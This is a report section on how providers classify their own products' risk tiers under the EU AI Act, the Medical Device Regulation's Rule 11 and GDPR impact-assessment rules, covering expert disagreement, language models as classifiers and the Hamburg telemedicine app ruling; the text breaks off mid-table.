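Interviews show that providers can be unsure how to classify their own systems. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups. One participant described the basic question as "Are we prohibited, high risk or are we low risk?" The researchers chose participants for their variety, so the results cannot show what share of all providers are unsure. The interviews also took place in September and October 2025, before the draft guidelines appeared.

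### What happens when staff classify their own systems

Schnitzer and colleagues come closer to measuring errors because their participants, employees of one large company, classified systems they actually worked on. The participants had trouble with the terms "safety component" and "AI system". They were also unsure what counts as direct interaction with a person or as synthetic content, which decides whether a system has transparency duties. An engineer could answer the high-risk questions correctly and still miss the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI.

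The researchers watched 11 people use their questionnaire and later asked them to rate a series of statements. Of the ten who replied, half agreed that they had felt confident using it on their own. Only a quarter agreed that the wording of the questions had caused difficulty, but the true share may be higher, because the researchers had sometimes explained a question when a participant asked.

The other 67 participants worked without an observer. The questionnaire offered them definitions, examples, links to the law and an expert's contact details. They opened the definitions and examples most often. Only six people (9%) opened the expert's details, even though participants rated access to an expert above any other form of support. Twenty-one people reported difficulty with particular questions, so at least 15 of them never opened the expert's details.

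One explanation is that most people could solve their problem with an example. Another is that people underestimate how much a wrong answer matters, or don't want to bother a colleague. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations, but a company should not assume that staff will ask for legal help. It could automatically send certain answers to a lawyer, such as any answer stating that a product law does not require an outside assessment.

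Schnitzer and colleagues saw several participants misread a term and reach the wrong tier, but do not report how many. They describe an earlier study by Hanif and others that did focus on accuracy and tested whether people without legal training could use a decision tree to classify systems. That study used a draft of the Act, and a test with a researcher's tool differs from the decisions providers make for themselves.

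### How far experts agree

*ExploreGen* (Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on how consistent expert reviewers are. The study used the language model GPT-4 to generate 138 uses of facial recognition and related technology and label each as prohibited, high-risk, or limited or low risk. Three compliance experts then reviewed each use. The model's label matched the majority view in 94.5% of cases.

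The experts agreed with one another much less. Herdel and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.49. This statistic measures how far the share of reviewer pairs that chose the same tier for the same use exceeds the share expected by chance, which is the share that would match if reviewers picked tiers at random but used each tier as often as the group did overall.

kappa = (P − C) / (1 − C)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

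GPT-4 labelled 7% of the uses prohibited, 48% high-risk and 45% limited or low risk. If the experts used the tiers in about the same proportions, two of them would agree by chance about 44% of the time (0.07² + 0.48² + 0.45²). A kappa of 0.49 then implies that they would actually agree about 71% of the time, and so choose different tiers for about three uses in ten.

The experts also saw the model's label and its reasons before they answered, and Herdel and colleagues suggest that some may have just accepted the label. That would raise the 94.5% match and probably the agreement among the experts, so experts who worked without the label might disagree even more often. But many of the experts may not have been specialists in the Act. Nine of the 13 joined through an online research platform, where the team looked for people likely to review AI systems as part of a legal role. Lawyers who work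 on the Act every day might do better.

Some of the disagreements came from applying the wrong test. One expert wanted to move a bank's identity check into the high-risk tier because of the "high chance for fraud", but the tier depends on whether the law lists the use, not on a general danger of fraud.

Another use was identifying suspects in video footage for criminal investigations. GPT-4 labelled it high-risk. Two experts called it prohibited, and the third thought it should be limited or low risk because the police need such evidence. The ban on remote biometric identification by police covers only real-time use, while Annex III lists sensitive biometric and policing uses as high-risk. The model's answer therefore seems closest to the law, although none of the experts chose it. The scoring method still counts it as an error because two experts agreed on a different tier.

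Kappa depends on how common each tier is, so the figure of 0.49 shouldn't be applied to every collection of AI systems. If only 5% of a company's systems were high-risk and the rest were minimal-risk, two reviewers would agree on about 90% of systems by chance. Even if they agreed on 95%, kappa would be just under 0.5. The facial recognition experts had a similar kappa but disagreed far more often. Reports of kappa should therefore include the plain agreement rate and the number of systems in each tier.

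Legal experts also differ on whether a system complies with the Act's requirements, which is a separate question from its risk tier. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), three legal experts reviewed each excerpt from a set of technical documents after training on the relevant articles. Their agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. The researchers considered this moderate, but too low for strong conclusions. The result suggests that training alone does not remove disagreement about compliance.

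### Language models as classifiers

A provider with hundreds of AI systems may want a language model to classify them, and an auditor may want one to check the provider's classifications. Results so far vary with the task, the model and the scoring method.

In the 2026 startup study, the models' label matched the human reviewers' final label for 501 of the 559 startups, or 89.6%. The models labelled 197 startups high-risk, and the reviewers moved 55 of these to a lower tier, which accounts for most of the differences. They moved none up into the high-risk tier. Without human review, the reported high-risk share would have been 35% instead of 25%.

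This could mean that the models were cautious and missed nothing, or that the reviewers were less suspicious of a low-risk label. The two reviewers saw the models' label before making their own judgement, and a reviewer who reads "low-risk" followed by a plausible explanation has little reason to look further. The appliedAI Institute for Europe does not report how often the two reviewers agreed. It says it chose a simple review method because it aimed to explore, not to certify anyone's tier. The 89.6% is therefore better read as the rate at which reviewers accepted the models' work than as accuracy. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also well over a year old.

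Results in the *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* show a similar bias towards higher tiers, in this case for minimal-risk scenarios. Its software recognised most high-risk scenarios but only 29% of the 99 minimal-risk ones. It put the other 70 or so in a higher tier, apparently mostly limited risk. A company that used this software would spend time on transparency duties it did not have. The test used a fairly small model in a basic setup, and legal experts had not validated the labels, so the results are weak evidence about what a better system could do.

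Errors in the other direction can happen when a description leaves something out. *Atlas of AI Risks* (Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2024), by a team that overlaps with Herdel and colleagues, evaluated 138 facial recognition uses from the same generation method. The model and the human reviewers agreed on 90% of them. All the disagreements concerned 14 uses that the model labelled low risk but for which the reviewers found too little information to choose a tier.

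This pattern should worry an auditor despite the 90% agreement. The model gave 62 uses the limited or low-risk label, and the reviewers thought 14 of those labels, nearly a quarter, lacked sufficient evidence. Those 14 uses may turn out to be low risk once someone supplies the missing facts. But a provider that wants a low tier could get one by writing a vague description, without saying anything false. The evidence is also limited because three outside experts labelled only 18 of the uses, and the authors assessed the other 120 themselves.

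Giving the model an "uncertain" option partly solves the problem. The appliedAI Institute for Europe did this and also asked each model to list what further information it needed. Such a list is more useful than a confident guess because a provider can take it to the engineers who built the system.

Newer models answer most questions about the Act correctly. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested five specialised assistants and three general-purpose systems on 110 questions about the Act. Two of the general-purpose systems used GPT-5.5, one with web search and one with a tool that retrieved passages from documents. These two answered 85% to 89% of the questions fully correctly, and the best specialised assistant reached 90%. The specialised products therefore offered little or no improvement in correctness over GPT-5.5, although the two best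 gave shorter answers and scored higher overall.

Some of the recorded errors are doubtful. The tested systems most often failed two questions about whether an AI system is high-risk if it only structures information, or only detects patterns in past decisions, for a use listed in Annex III. The answer key required a clear "no" and rejected "not necessarily". But the exemption for such tasks doesn't apply if the system profiles people, so "not necessarily" is the more accurate answer. Virgolin and colleagues acknowledge that the two failures may partly reflect the question writer's preference for decisive answers.

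Two disputed questions out of 110 can change a score by less than two percentage points, so the general result stands. A more serious problem would arise if a company used this answer key to train or select its assistant, because the key would favour a tool that confidently tells providers they are exempt without first asking about profiling.

The questions also test knowledge of the law as it stood on 1 May 2026, before the amendment. Most do not require the assistant to work out from a product's documents what it really does. A model could answer every question correctly and still misclassify a system whose documentation omits a ranking function.

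### What it would take to measure the error rate

Measuring how often classifications are wrong would require comparing the tiers providers chose with a reference classification. Existing studies each supply at most one of these. The appliedAI Institute for Europe had reviewers assign tiers but did not ask the startups which tier they had chosen. Schnitzer and colleagues and the Dutch audit recorded people's own choices, without independent tiers for comparison.

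The simplest next step would be to ask the 628 startups for their own classifications and compare the answers. Many may not have a final one, because the high-risk rules do not apply yet. Startups that refuse to answer might also have less accurate classifications than those that agree, which would make the measured error rate too low.

Researchers would have to start from products on sale, including those whose sellers don't call them AI, and ask each provider which risk tier it chose and why. The EU database would be a more convenient starting point, but it leaves out providers that wrongly concluded they had nothing to register.

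The reviewers should see the technical documentation and sales materials, and try the product where possible. They should choose a tier before they see the provider's choice or a model's label. At least two people should review each system under the same dated version of the law, and they should be allowed to answer "cannot tell". If they give that answer for a third of the systems, leaving those systems out could make the error rate look much lower or higher than it is.

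Disagreement among reviewers also limits how well the result measures providers' errors. If two experts classify three systems in ten differently, a provider who differs from one expert on three in ten may be no less accurate than the other expert. The analysis would therefore have to correct for reviewers' mistakes before treating the rate of disagreement between providers and reviewers as an error rate. Market surveillance authorities could run such a study more easily than academics because they can require a provider to hand over its documents.

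## Medical software: choosing a device class or claiming to be no device

Makers of medical software were choosing their products' risk tier long before the AI Act, and at least one choice has ended up in court. In the EU, the manufacturer decides whether its software is a medical device and, if so, which of four classes it belongs to. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has governed both decisions since May 2021, when it replaced a directive from 1993. In the United States, the harder decision is often whether the software is a device at all.

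### Why the line between class I and class IIa matters

All medical device software in the EU must meet the same general safety and performance requirements, according to *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026) by COCIR, a trade association for makers of medical imaging and health IT. The software's class determines how much of the manufacturer's work a notified body checks. The checks in this table come mainly from Kyhlstedt's *The need for action by evaluators and decision makers in Europe* (2022).

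| Class | Risk | What a notified body checks |
|---|---|---|
| I | Low | Nothing; the manufacturer declares conformity itself |
| IIa | Medium | The quality system, before sale and every year, and a sample of the technical documents |
| IIb | Increased | The same, with follow-up reviews of the documents |
| III | High | The documents for every new product, and a fuller review of the clinical evidence |

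Moving from class I to class IIa is a big step for a small company because it requires an audit by a notified body. OpenRegulatory's *The MDR Class I Software Situation* estimates that the audit delays a launch by at least a year and costs a mid-five-figure sum. The consultancy helps startups with certification, so it sees these costs first-hand but also earns money from the problem.

If a manufacturer wrongly assigns its software to class I, that error can also keep the software out of the AI Act's high-risk tier, unless Annex III lists the use, as it does for emergency patient triage.

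Kyhlstedt argues that poor products have reached patients, probably because nobody outside the company had to check the evidence for class I products. A systematic review by Freeman and colleagues had found that smartphone apps for assessing skin cancer risk performed poorly and inconsistently, and could falsely reassure people with malignant lesions. Kyhlstedt found that the requirements of the 1993 directive already covered these failings.

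That explanation is plausible, but it comes from comparing legal texts, not from comparing self-declared apps with apps a notified body had reviewed. Notified bodies can also fail. Kyhlstedt mentions an undercover investigation in which *The BMJ* and other publications used a fake hip implant to show how a substandard product could win approval.

The skin cancer apps may also have been in the right class. The directive put most software in class I, where a manufacturer could sell a bad product that no outsider had examined.

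### When software is not a device

The usual guide to this question is the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG)'s *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2019), revised in June 2025. The group consists of representatives of the member states, and its guidance is not binding.

Under the steps in the 2019 edition, software is a device in its own right if it meets three conditions. It must do more with data than store, archive, transmit, losslessly compress or simply search it. It must do this for the benefit of individual patients, and it must have a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease. Software that only drives medical hardware has no medical purpose of its own, but the law still covers it as part of the hardware or as an accessory.

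Hospital software for invoicing or planning shifts is not a medical device because its purpose is not medical. A medical atlas is not one either, because it isn't for the benefit of an individual patient. Software that increases the contrast of a finding on a scan to help a doctor decide what to do is a device, but software that changes the same image only to make it look nicer is usually not.

According to the MDCG, the risk of harm, even from a malfunction, is not a criterion for whether software is a device, so dangerous software does not automatically count as one. Risk matters only afterwards, when the manufacturer chooses a class.

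The answer therefore depends heavily on the intended purpose, which, as under the AI Act, includes what the manufacturer writes in its sales materials. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot for writing and coding can argue that the chatbot is not a device, even though some people will ask it about chest pain. That argument is much weaker if the company's advertisements show someone asking the chatbot to diagnose a rash. The draft AI Act guidelines can also count uses that a provider merely fails to exclude, so a chatbot's medical use could count under the AI Act but not under medical device law.

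### Rule 11 and the other software rules

Once the manufacturer accepts that its software is a device, it turns to the classification rules in Annex VIII of the MDR. Rule 11 covers most software:

- Software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions is class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration.
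- Software that monitors physiological processes is class IIa, or class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger.
- All other software is class I.

A manufacturer that checks only Rule 11 can still get the class wrong. COCIR notes that the 2025 edition of the MDCG guidance also cites Rule 15, which puts contraception apps in class IIb, and Rule 22, which puts therapeutic software in class III if it has a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how the patient is managed. Software that drives or influences hardware, such as a surgical robot, takes the hardware's class unless another rule leads to a higher one. If several rules apply, the device takes the highest class they give.

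A fertility app's class depends on its purpose. OpenRegulatory found a fertility-tracking app among the class I examples in another MDCG document. An app that predicts fertile days to help people conceive can be class I, while one that predicts them to prevent pregnancy is class IIb. The two apps might use the same calculation, but a mistake in the second can cause an unwanted pregnancy.

### A symptom checker and three skin apps

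Suppose a company sells a symptom checker that lists a person's likely conditions and advises them how soon to see a doctor. It is a device because it processes information about an individual for a diagnostic purpose. Rule 11 puts it in at least class IIa because people use the result to decide whether to seek a diagnosis or treatment.

Whether the checker belongs in a higher class depends on what a wrong answer could do. If it covers chest pain, it might tell someone having a heart attack to rest at home, which is a reason to consider class III. Rule 11 is about information that somebody else uses to make a decision, so if the company replies that its software only informs the user's decision, it is describing the normal case under the rule.

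The company could instead sell a searchable encyclopedia of illnesses, which would not be a device because it only retrieves general information. Adding a disclaimer to the symptom checker would be a much less convincing way to avoid classification as a device. All the skin cancer apps in Freeman and colleagues' review had disclaimers telling users to treat the results only as a guide, but people could still rely on the results.

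An app that uses photographs of skin could fall on either side of the line:

- A photo diary that only stores pictures of a mole, for the user to look at later, is probably not a device.
- An app that estimates from a picture how likely the mole is to be cancer is a device in at least class IIa. Since a missed melanoma can be fatal, its manufacturer would need a good reason not to choose class III.
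- An app that sends the picture to a dermatologist, who makes the diagnosis, is harder to classify. Judges in Hamburg disagreed about one.

### The Hamburg ruling

The Hamburg app let patients photograph a skin problem, fill in a questionnaire about their medical history and send both to a dermatologist. The dermatologist could ask for more pictures or information by chat before giving a diagnosis. DocCheck, a medical news site, identifies the company behind the app as Dermanostic. The manufacturer had declared the app a class I device.

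A competitor argued that the app belonged in class IIa or higher and applied for an interim order to keep it off the market. CMS's *OLG Hamburg zum Inverkehrbringen medizinischer Software* reports that the first-instance decisions differed. In January 2024 the Regional Court decided that the app did not have to be in class IIa, according to Taylor Wessing (2024). The Higher Regional Court reversed this on 20 June 2024, ruling that nobody may market the app for its stated purpose without certification in class IIa, IIb or III.

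The dispute was largely about the meaning of "provide" in Rule 11. According to A&O Shearman's *Telemedicine software under scrutiny*, the appeal judges held that software provides information even if it only passes the information on, without generating it or filtering the pictures. They reasoned that the MDR aims for a high level of health protection and that the abstract risk to patients was too high for class I.

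The law firm A&O Shearman disagrees with the ruling, arguing that the patient provides the information and the app merely forwards it. If forwarding were enough, the firm argues, any messaging software that carries diagnostic information would have to be class IIa. It also thinks the judges should have considered the specific risk this app poses. It argues that sending a picture does not in itself make a misdiagnosis more likely, that the dermatologist can ask for a better picture, and that no certification can prevent a doctor from misreading one.

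The point about better pictures is only partly convincing, because the dermatologist has to notice that something is wrong. If the app compresses a photograph so much that an irregular border looks smooth, the picture may seem adequate. A notified body could check for this kind of fault, even though it can't check the doctor's judgement.

The objection about messaging software is better, but it may show that the app is not a device, rather than that it belongs in a different class. Under the MDCG guidance, software that only communicates is not a device, so Rule 11 does not apply to it. In *No, Telemedicine Software Is Not Class IIa Under The MDR*, written about an earlier decision in Hamburg, the consultancy OpenRegulatory points out that the guidance names telemedicine systems as an example of communication systems, and complains that neither the court nor the defendant mentioned this.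 A&O Shearman reports that German academics later criticised the appeal court for not asking whether the app was a device at all.

There are serious arguments both that the app was no device and that it was class IIa. The manufacturer chose class I, which looks the hardest to defend. If the app has a medical purpose, it is to help a dermatologist make a diagnosis, which is very close to the wording of Rule 11.

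The ruling has limits as a reference classification because it came from interim proceedings in one German region, and other courts may disagree. It also concerns the app's purpose as the manufacturer had described it. A modified version later escaped the ban, according to the headline of Medtech Insight's *Modified Dermatology App Now Escapes Ban As German Court Cases Continue*.

### Competitors who sue

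The Hamburg case was based on competition law, according to Taylor Wessing (2025), and did not start with an inspector. German competition law allows a company to take action against a rival that gains an advantage by breaking market rules. A company that has paid for certification has a reason to object if a rival sells a similar product without it. It also knows the market and can read the rival product's intended purpose in the user manual or the advertising.

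This makes competitors useful at finding underclassified products, but they will miss some kinds more than others. If every company in a market has chosen class I, none of them has much to gain from a lawsuit that could force them all into class IIa. A product without a close rival is also fairly safe from a lawsuit. And competitors will rarely sue because a product's class is too high, so court cases are no evidence of how common overclassification is.

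A competitor may also sue more for commercial advantage than to protect patients, since an interim ban can badly hurt a small company even if it wins later. The court still has to decide whether the classification is right, so a bad motive doesn't make the case wrong. But such motives are a reason not to treat the number of lawsuits as a measure of the number of classification errors.

### Products that moved up and products that were wrong

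The best-known figures on medical software come from the Dutch National Institute for Public Health and the Environment (RIVM), which in 2018 compared how the old directive and the MDR would classify software. Kyhlstedt reports that 24 of 33 products in class I under the directive (73%) would move to class IIa or higher, and two of 16 in class IIa (about 12%) would also move up.

These figures are not error rates, because a manufacturer whose product was among the 24 could have classified it correctly under the directive. Any mistake would have come later, if the manufacturer carried the old class over to the new law without checking Rule 11. RIVM also did its study before the MDCG published its guidance in October 2019, and reviewers who followed that guidance might leave fewer than nine of the 33 products in class I.

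The change of law still matters for software audits. In its 2025 proposal to revise the MDR, the European Commission explains that the transition period for older devices will end in December 2027 or December 2028, depending on the class and on certain conditions. An auditor who finds a class I app that Rule 11 would put in class IIa should first ask which law the manufacturer relied on, because the app may be lawfully on the market under the old one.

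OpenRegulatory's list is more relevant to misclassification, because it covers software that manufacturers put in class I under the MDR. It contains 23 products, many of them German apps for patients with conditions such as depression, tinnitus, diabetes and migraine. Some authorities might dispute these classifications. OpenRegulatory heard that one authority considered software for treating depression to be at least class IIa, although a depression app called deprexis was on sale as class I. The consultancy warns that such reports are anecdotes.

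The manufacturers of these apps may well have a defensible argument. A program that guides a patient through exercises arguably treats the patient directly rather than providing information for a decision about treatment, so it would fall under "all other software", which is class I. Someone who reads Rule 11 more broadly could argue that a program which chooses the next exercise from the patient's answers is making or informing a therapeutic decision.

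OpenRegulatory also found that Tebonin, an app for people with dizziness, had moved from class I to class IIa. The consultancy does not know why. The authority may have objected, or the manufacturer may have added features that required the higher class.

| Evidence | Result | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| RIVM's comparison of the two laws | 24 of 33 class I products and 2 of 16 class IIa products move up | The law changed |
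| OpenRegulatory's list | 23 products on sale as class I under the MDR | Unknown, because nobody has independently classified them all |
| Tebonin | Moved from class I to class IIa | New features or a correction |
| The Hamburg app | Appeal court required class IIa or higher | Wrong under the law in force, according to that court |

Only the last row shows an error under the law in force, and it has no denominator. The list of 23 products is not a random sample either. OpenRegulatory built it partly from a directory of German apps that doctors can prescribe and partly from Eudamed, the EU's device database. Researchers could instead draw a random sample of class I software from Eudamed, which can be filtered by class and by law, and have independent reviewers classify each product from its manual. As with the AI Act database, the sample would miss companies that wrongly decided they had nothing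 to register.

### The case that Rule 11 is unclear and too strict

One complaint from manufacturers is that they cannot tell which software still qualifies as class I. OpenRegulatory points out that the MDCG guidance leaves almost no room for class I software, yet such software is on the market, and authorities seem to apply their own criteria. It heard of one view that an app is class I if its users are mainly patients, but the wording of Rule 11 does not support this. A company may not learn that an authority disagrees with its classification until a surprise inspection, and may then have to withdraw its product.

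Lawyers also describe the rule slightly differently. Gleiss Lutz, a German law firm, writes that almost no medical device software is class I under the current wording. CMS's *Digital health apps and telemedicine in Germany* describes class I as still possible in principle, but notes that Germany tends to interpret the rules broadly. These views are compatible, but neither gives a startup much help in working out whether its own app is the exception.

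The other complaint is that Rule 11 puts harmless software under expensive review. Spitzenverband Digitale Gesundheitsversorgung, which represents digital health companies, calls the Hamburg ruling a hurdle for digital medicine in *OLG Hamburg Entscheidung über asynchrone Telemedizin birgt Herausforderungen* (2024), because it requires certification for software that collects no data of its own and only passes on patients' data in a structured form. OpenRegulatory says many startups stay out of the market or remove features to remain in class I. If two companies sell software with the same features and only one accepts class IIa, that company bears the costs and the other gets to market first.

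Limited capacity makes this worse. Kyhlstedt counted only 11 notified bodies authorised under the MDR in February 2020. The Commission puts the number at 51 in its proposal, but also acknowledges that bottlenecks have delayed certification.

The complaint about clarity seems well founded, since even judges in the same city disagreed. The complaint about strictness is harder to assess. A year's delay harms a company and perhaps patients who would have benefited from the app. But nobody knows how many of the apps that startups abandoned were any good, and the skin cancer apps show that software can look harmless and still miss a dangerous disease. And if a company drops a diagnostic function because it doesn't want to prove that the function works, the rule may be working as intended.

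### The proposal to relax Rule 11

The European Commission proposed a new Rule 11 in December 2025. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, Al Khayat said on the Commission's behalf that the aims were to match the class to clinical risk and to keep software with little effect on patients out of the higher classes.

Under the proposed rule, software would be class I by default. Exceptions would raise the class according to how serious the patient's situation is and how much the software's output influences care. The output can diagnose or treat, "drive" clinical management, or only "inform" it. Al Khayat conceded that it was complicated to "take a matrix and try to turn it into words".

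The table shows the classes the Commission appears to intend alongside an alternative from COCIR. COCIR would replace the distinction between driving and informing with one based on whether a healthcare professional oversees the output.

| Situation | Commission: diagnoses or treats | Commission: drives care | Commission: informs care | COCIR: no oversight | COCIR: oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
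| Critical | III | IIb | IIa | III | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa | IIb | IIa |
| Non-serious | IIa | IIa | IIa | I | I |

None of the Commission's nine combinations leads to class I, so COCIR doubts that any software would remain in that default class. It also warns that the exceptions overlap. Software that only informs care in a critical situation seems to meet the condition for class IIa and, if the rule is read literally, for class III as well. Since the highest matching class applies, the new rule could be stricter than the Commission intends.

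Commentators disagree about what the proposal would do. Baker McKenzie (2025) expects certain software to move to lower classes and no longer need a notified body. Bitkom (2026), a German digital industry association, welcomes the intention but thinks the draft fails to achieve it. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* says the text largely confirms that almost all medical software is at least class IIa. Bitkom and Solicitors Journal appear to be right, because the third exception puts non-serious situations in class IIa.

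COCIR also objects that manufacturers write the intended purpose themselves, so one could describe its software as "informing" care while a rival describes the same function as "driving" it. At present the choice of word usually makes little difference, because a notified body reviews the software either way. If the wording determined whether software stayed in class I, manufacturers would have a strong reason to choose "informing".

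This is a good argument, but it also applies to COCIR's own proposal. "Intended to be used with healthcare professional oversight" is also a statement of purpose, and a manufacturer could add it to the manual of an app whose users never see a doctor. COCIR answers that an authority can check whether a professional reviews the output before anyone acts on it and can override it. That seems easier to check than the difference between driving and informing, but the check would still come after the manufacturer had chosen the class.

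The proposed wording might also undo the Hamburg ruling. The new Rule 11 would cover software intended to "generate an output", whereas the current one covers software that provides information. An app that only forwards a patient's photograph arguably generates no output. If lawmakers want such apps to stay in class IIa, they should state this in the text rather than leave it to the courts.

None of this is law yet. In June 2026 the Council of the EU (2026) noted that Parliament aimed to vote on its position in early 2027. Parliament's health committee adopted its version on 3 December 2026, largely keeping the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. In its statement *MDR-Reform*, the pharmaceutical industry association Pharma Deutschland welcomes improvements to the classification rules. The TÜV-Verband, the association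 of German testing and certification organisations, warns that fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Both associations have a commercial interest in the outcome. Manufacturers have to use the current Rule 11 until Parliament and the Council agree on a text. A company that already labels its software class I because it expects the reform is underclassifying it.

### How software stays outside US device law

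The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes. Manufacturers of class I devices have only general duties, and most of these devices reach the market without review. Most class II devices need FDA clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Class III devices need full approval, based on evidence that they are safe and effective.

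A US manufacturer has less freedom to choose a class than a European one, because FDA regulations assign types of device to classes and the manufacturer has to find the type that matches its product. If no type matches, the product starts in class III, although the FDA can move it to a lower class. A manufacturer that is unsure can ask the FDA for its view.

Companies have more room to decide that their software is not a device. Two of the exclusions in section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act matter most here, and a company can rely on them without the FDA's prior permission.

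The exclusion for general wellness covers software that maintains or encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, curing, mitigating, preventing or treating a disease. An app that counts steps and encourages people to walk more qualifies. If the same app uses the wearer's pulse to warn of an irregular heartbeat, that function does not qualify because it is related to diagnosis. Many products fall between these two. A sleep tracker that reports "restless nights" sounds like a wellness product, but one that uses the same sensor and model to report "signs of sleep apnoea" names a disease.

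The exclusion for clinical decision support has four criteria, and software must meet all of them:

1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from an in vitro diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It is intended to support or give recommendations to a healthcare professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
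4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

The app that estimates cancer risk from a photograph of a mole fails the first criterion, assuming the photograph counts as a medical image. The symptom checker fails the third, because it advises patients. A company that sold the same symptom checker to doctors instead would have to show them which symptoms, records and guidelines led to each suggestion, and give them a real chance to disagree.

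The fourth criterion is likely to cause the most trouble for AI. A simple scoring system can list the five facts behind its result for a doctor to check, but a neural network that draws on hundreds of variables cannot. A language model can write a convincing explanation, but the explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so a doctor who reviews it may not be reviewing the basis for the recommendation. A doctor who has 30 seconds to act on a warning can hardly review its basis independently, however good the explanation is.

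COCIR's proposal and the US exclusion both rely on a professional who can check the software. Under COCIR's rule, a doctor-facing symptom checker for serious illnesses would still be a class IIa device, while in the US it might not be a device. A company that sells it in both markets cannot copy its American conclusion into its European file, because under the current Rule 11 the doctor's use of the output for a diagnosis is what puts the software in class IIa or higher.

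## Data protection impact assessments: deciding whether one is needed

Data protection law in effect divides processing into two tiers, depending on whether it needs a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The data controller has to choose the tier before any assessment takes place. If it decides that a high risk is unlikely, it usually writes nothing that an outsider will see. A wrong decision is therefore even harder to find than a wrong exemption under the AI Act, which should leave an entry in a database.

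### The test in Article 35

Article 35 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before processing that is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, particularly if it uses new technologies. The UK's version of the GDPR has the same test. *When do we need to do a DPIA?*, guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), defines risk as the potential for significant physical, material or non-material harm. A controller must consider how likely and how severe that harm could be.

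The test is slightly circular, because a controller has to judge the risk to decide whether to assess it. In practice, the first judgement is a quick screening for warning signs. The DPIA itself takes much more work, because it has to describe the processing, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people and set out measures to address those risks.

Article 35 lists three cases that always need a DPIA:

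- systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people, including profiling, that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects
- large-scale processing of sensitive data, such as health data, or of data about criminal convictions
- systematic, large-scale monitoring of a place open to the public

As worded, the first case does not require the decision itself to be automated. A manager who reads a software-generated score before refusing someone a promotion is still basing the decision on an automated evaluation. Adding a person at the end does not take the system out of this category, and the same is true under Annex III of the AI Act.

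The list is not exhaustive, so a controller whose processing fits none of the three cases still has to apply the general test.

### Nine criteria and a rule of two

To make the general test easier to apply, European regulators set out nine criteria in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017). The Working Party was their joint advisory body until the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) replaced it in 2018. The criteria are:

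1. evaluating or scoring people, including profiling and prediction
2. automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects
3. systematic monitoring
4. sensitive or highly personal data, which can include emails and diaries as well as health records
5. large-scale processing
6. matching or combining datasets in a way people would not reasonably expect
7. data about vulnerable people, including children, patients and employees
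8. new technology, or an innovative use of technology
9. processing that prevents people from exercising a right or using a service or contract

As a rule of thumb, processing that meets two of these criteria needs a DPIA. The Article 29 Working Party adds that one criterion can be enough in some cases, but does not specify which. Processing that meets two criteria does not always need a DPIA. In the Working Party's examples, a doctor working alone meets two by handling sensitive data about vulnerable people, but probably does not need one. A hospital that handles its patients' genetic and health data on a large scale probably does.

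The criteria also overlap. The Working Party illustrates both the first and the ninth with a bank that checks customers against a credit reference database, so a single activity can count twice. The total is therefore a poor measure of how risky the processing is, although it can still be a good reason to look further.

The Working Party counts the criteria for needing a DPIA regardless of the measures the controller plans to take. One of its examples, an archive of sensitive research data in which codes replace people's names, probably still needs a DPIA. A company can easily make the mistake of deciding that it needs no DPIA because it encrypts its data and limits who can see it. This assumes the result of the assessment, in which somebody has to explain how far each safeguard reduces the risk.

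If it is unclear whether a DPIA is needed, the Working Party recommends doing one. If a controller's processing matches the criteria but the controller still considers a high risk unlikely, it should record its reasons and the views of its data protection officer. The GDPR does not require controllers to publish even a finished DPIA, so this record will normally stay in the controller's files.

Anyone reviewing a controller's decision should first ask for the note recording it. If the note is dated and goes through the criteria, the reviewer can disagree with particular answers. If there is no note, the reviewer cannot tell whether the controller forgot to record its answer or never considered the question.

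### National lists and borrowed assessments

Each national data protection authority must publish a list of processing that needs a DPIA, and may publish another of processing that does not. *High Risk Categorisations in GDPR vs AI Act* draws on the lists of all 27 EU countries and three others in the European Economic Area, so a multinational company may have many lists to check. Compilations save time, but *National DPIA blacklists* dates from January 2020 and is a risky guide to AI tools that companies are buying in 2026.

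A controller has to do a DPIA for any use that is on a list of processing that needs one, but a use that isn't on the list may still need a DPIA under the general test.

A controller can sometimes rely on an existing assessment. A railway operator could cover the cameras in all its stations with one DPIA, and several town councils setting up similar camera systems could share one. The processing has to be very similar in nature, scope, context, purpose and risk.

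Under the Working Party's guidelines, an organisation that deploys somebody else's product can draw on the supplier's DPIA but must still do its own for the way it uses the product. The company that makes a hospital's X-ray software may know how its model handles images, but it doesn't know which staff will see the results or how long the hospital will keep them. If the hospital relies on the supplier's DPIA alone, nobody has assessed those points.

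### An AI assistant that reads staff messages

Suppose a company with 400 employees adds an AI assistant to its internal chat to summarise long discussions for people who missed them. A year later, the company switches on a second function that scores each employee's responsiveness and teamwork from their messages. Managers look at the scores when setting bonuses.

| Criterion | Summaries | Performance scores |
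|---|---|---|
| Evaluation or scoring | No, if they only condense what people wrote | Yes |
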